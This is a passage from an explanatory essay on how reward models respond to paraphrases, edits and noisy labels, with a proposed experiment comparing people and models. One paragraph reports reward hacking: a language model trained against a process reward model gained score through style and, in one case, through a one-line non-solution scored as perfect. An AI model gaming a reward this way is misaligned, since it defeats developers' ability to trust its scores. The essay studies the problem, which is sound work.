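Suppressing the features that these rewordings activated too strongly restored the correct ranking for 44% of the reversed pairs in the smaller Skywork model, but lowered the model's score on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%. The score fell to between 58% and 60% whichever of four sets of features the researchers suppressed. Much of the loss may have come from their method, which replaces the network's activity with the autoencoder's approximation of it, though the overactivated features may also carry distinctions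 people care about. A learned correction that left the activity alone restored 33% of the reversed pairs and kept the score at 83.0%.

Some changes in wording should matter to people. In one example, a gentle reply to someone who drinks to feel better became a breezier one that began with "Wow" and called alcohol the person's "go-to for unwinding". The advice stayed much the same, but some people would think less of the new reply. A reward model that scored the new reply lower might be responding to tone as a person would.

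### Small edits that should matter

A reward model that ignored all small changes would pass every paraphrase test but miss serious mistakes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether process reward models, which score each step of a written solution, can both ignore paraphrases and detect mistakes. They changed mathematics problems or their solutions and recorded the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

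| Change | Qwen model | Skywork model |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Reorder a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rephrasing barely changed either model's scores, but errors affected the two models' scores very differently. The Qwen model's average drop of 0.78 for false assumptions is misleading, because the model gave some of the corrupted solutions no credit and left the scores of many others almost unchanged. The table has no human scores, so we don't know what the right drop would be. In one example, the added text assumes that two numbers are both greater than 20. If the later steps never use this assumption, a teacher might reasonably take off only a few marks.

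Counting changed characters would rank these edits in the wrong order. In one problem, Jeff walks 3 miles to work and back, five times a week. Changing the question to 8 miles and seven times a week alters only two numbers but makes the old solution wrong. Rephrasing the solution can change most of its words without making it incorrect. Physical distance had the same problem in the example of the man in the path of the car.

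Forcing a reward model's score to vary smoothly with the text can remove real distinctions. Suppose the Bradley–Terry score can change by at most 0.1 per word changed. Replacing "10" with "100" in a dose then lowers the score by at most 0.1, so the model predicts that people will choose the safe reply at most 52.5% of the time. If people who understand the difference choose it 95% of the time, the limit has to be at least about 2.94 per word. But a paraphrase that changes 20 words could then move the score by 59, so the limit would no longer prevent large score changes when only the wording differs.

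A better approach is to train the reward model to distinguish changes that should matter from those that shouldn't. *reWordBench* found that training a model to be more consistent across changes that shouldn't matter also improved the outputs of an AI system it guided. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) add training examples of both kinds. They have a language model make a reply better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and train the reward model to prefer the better version. They also attach pairs of replies to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie, since neither reply answers it. This raised average accuracy on the original RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with larger gains in safety and reasoning.

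*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the embedding into two parts. One part predicts the reward. The other is meant to hold features such as length and flattery, and training discourages it from carrying any information about the reward. In each of these methods, a person, a language model or the preference data still has to determine which differences matter.

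Reward model scores that are stable on ordinary text can also become less stable on text optimized to score highly. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model to maximise the score from a smaller Skywork process reward model. Its average score on new problems rose from 0.246 to 0.641, but rephrasing its solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on style. The rest didn't reflect correct solutions either, since accuracy on the training problems never rose above 4%. When the Qwen model scored the solutions instead, the language model learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This got a perfect score because it contained no wrong step, and accuracy fell to zero.

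More capable systems may find such weaknesses sooner. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained systems of several sizes against a reward model that reasons before judging. The quality of the largest system, with 8 billion parameters, peaked after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter system peaked at about 320 steps, and the smaller ones near the end of training. The paper doesn't establish why. It also measures quality with another learned model, so it warns against treating gains on that measure as independent evidence about human preferences.

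### What people don't notice

People aren't a perfectly stable standard for comparison. In Wu's experiment, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of replies. After four of each person's choices, the next page showed the rejected reply as the one they had picked and asked them to justify it. People didn't point out the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never pointed one out. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star and, after the swap, praised the accuracy of a reply that called Lucifer a planet.

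Psychologists call this choice blindness, and Wu takes it as evidence that people construct preferences when asked instead of consulting stable ones. A milder explanation is that many of the replies were close in value, so people had little reason to remember which they had picked. The experiment can't easily separate these explanations, because people saw only one reply when they wrote their justifications. Some may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some sign of awareness. The swaps give the council a reason not to rely on a resident's single answer or her explanation of it, though they don't show that the original choices were wrong.

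Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some of the labels. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies shrank much faster. It halved with about 16% of labels reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and with about 33% reversed for one with 2 billion.

The Bradley–Terry model explains how this can happen. Suppose people choose the better of two replies 90% of the time, which corresponds to a utility difference of 2.2. If someone reverses a sixth of the labels at random, the better reply wins only 77% of the time. A model can still rank the two replies correctly, but the apparent utility difference falls to 1.2. An analyst who estimated L from these scores would get little more than half the true figure and couldn't detect the error from the model's ranking accuracy.

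Reversing the labels on the closest calls, the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. As random label errors increased from zero to 30%, the correlation between score and reply length rose from 0.16 to 0.29. When half the labels were reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 replies was no better than choosing at random, although the highest score kept rising as the number of replies grew.

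### Making new comparisons from small steps

Tao and colleagues rely on smoothness to create preference data without asking anyone. Their method, LENS, works in four steps:

1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each reply's embedding from 4,096 numbers to 16 and can approximately reconstruct it.
2. Add a little random noise to the 16 numbers and keep the most plausible results.
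3. Expand these back into embeddings of imaginary replies.
4. Assume that the imaginary versions of preferred replies are still better than those of rejected ones, and train the reward model on the old and new pairs together.

The last step requires that small movements in the embeddings don't reverse preferences. To guarantee this, Tao and colleagues assume that the best possible reward network is Hölder smooth, with constant C and an exponent β of at most 1. If each reply's embedding moves by at most s, the better reply's reward can fall by at most C·s^β and the worse one's can rise by at most the same amount, so their ranking can't reverse if the original gap in reward was more than 2C·s^β.

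This condition can be hard to meet. With the noise they used, the 16 numbers move by at most about 0.64 with 95% confidence, and imperfect reconstruction moves the embedding by about 0.83 on average. If β, C and the decoder's Lipschitz constant were all 1, the guarantee would cover only pairs with a gap above 2.9, where people choose the better reply about 95% of the time, and most comparisons are less clear than that.

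The method raised the average score of the chosen replies from 1.43 to about 1.95 when it expanded 1,000 comparisons fourfold, and to about 2.2 when it expanded them eightfold. Having a language model write new replies and a reward model rank them reached only 1.93 after an eightfold expansion. Noise with a variance of 0.01 gave a score of 1.96, compared with 1.63 for a variance of 0.001 and 1.51 for a variance of 1.0.

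Adding noise directly to the original embeddings produced scores between 1.32 and 1.46, which was no reliable improvement. So small steps in the compressed space preserved something useful that small steps in the original space didn't. But Tao and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to push preferred and rejected replies apart. Its distances therefore partly reflect the preferences, so it is less surprising that preferences change slowly over them.

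Their theorem about learning from the new data doesn't explain the success either. It compares an error from having few comparisons, which shrinks as N^(−0.5) for N original comparisons, with a bias from the imaginary replies, which shrinks only as N^(−0.26), so the bias matters relatively more as N grows. The proof mistakenly reverses an inequality and concludes that the method helps above about 66 original comparisons. With the paper's own constants, the bound favours the method only below 66. At 1,000 comparisons, the bound on the error is 0.49 without imaginary replies and 0.93 with an unlimited supply. Yet the method improved results at every size tested, from 100 comparisons to 50,000, so it must work for a reason the bound leaves out.

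The Hölder assumption is about a network, not about people. Tao and colleagues justify it by noting that standard networks with bounded weights are continuous, which would also be true of a network trained on random labels. They measured success with another reward model and with GPT-4, which preferred a system trained with their method in 61% of comparisons. This is good evidence that nearby points in the compressed space get similar scores from AI judges. We would need human judgments of replies from that space to know whether people agree.

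### From the model to the person

If a reward model predicts people's choices on new text, those choices must be regular enough to predict from the features the model uses, at least for text like the test items. This doesn't limit how steeply people's values can change in other cases. If people react sharply to a kind of error that appears in 1% of the test pairs, a model that always gets those pairs wrong could still score 99%.

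How sharply a reward model's score changes is even weaker evidence of how much people care. When a vision-language model contradicts itself on two wordings of the same instruction, that is an error in the model, and people may still be consistent. A score may also change gradually because the model's designers made it smooth. Repeated failure to learn a preference would be some evidence that people's values are irregular, but the embedding might lack a feature they care about.

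A better test would measure people and models on the same edits. Researchers could take 300 ordinary replies and make three edited versions of each: a paraphrase, a version with different formatting or length, and one where changing a few characters introduces an important error. Forty people would compare each edited reply with its original, without knowing which was which. This would produce 36,000 judgments, which the researchers could convert to utility differences on the Bradley–Terry scale. The sampling error for a single pair would be about 8 percentage points, small enough to identify strong reactions. To estimate weaker ones, the researchers could check whether the 300 results for each type of edit vary more than chance would produce.

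Both replies should stay visible until participants finish answering, and some participants should see the same pair again later with the positions switched. Half of the participants should also see the changed words highlighted, with an explanation of any error. If a wrong dose matters only to this half, people care about it but tend to overlook it. The researchers could also raise the dose from 10 mg to 11, 12, 15, 20 and eventually 100 mg to see whether the reply's value falls steadily or drops sharply at some point.

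The model would score the same replies. Noisy labels shrink its scores, so the researchers should first rescale the scores to match people's choices between ordinary replies. They could then compare the results for each kind of edit.

| People's reaction | Model's reaction | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Nothing for this kind of edit |
| Weak | Strong | Train the model to ignore it |
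| Strong | Weak | Train the model to notice it, and avoid further smoothing |
| Strong | Strong | Check that both prefer the same version |

Different kinds of edit should be kept separate. Suppose a paraphrase changes value by 0.2 for people and a wrong dose changes it by 3, while the model's score changes by 1 in both cases. The model is then five times as sensitive as people to wording and only a third as sensitive to the dose. Averaging over the two edits hides both errors, because the average change is 1.6 for people and 1 for the model, which makes the model seem only slightly too smooth.
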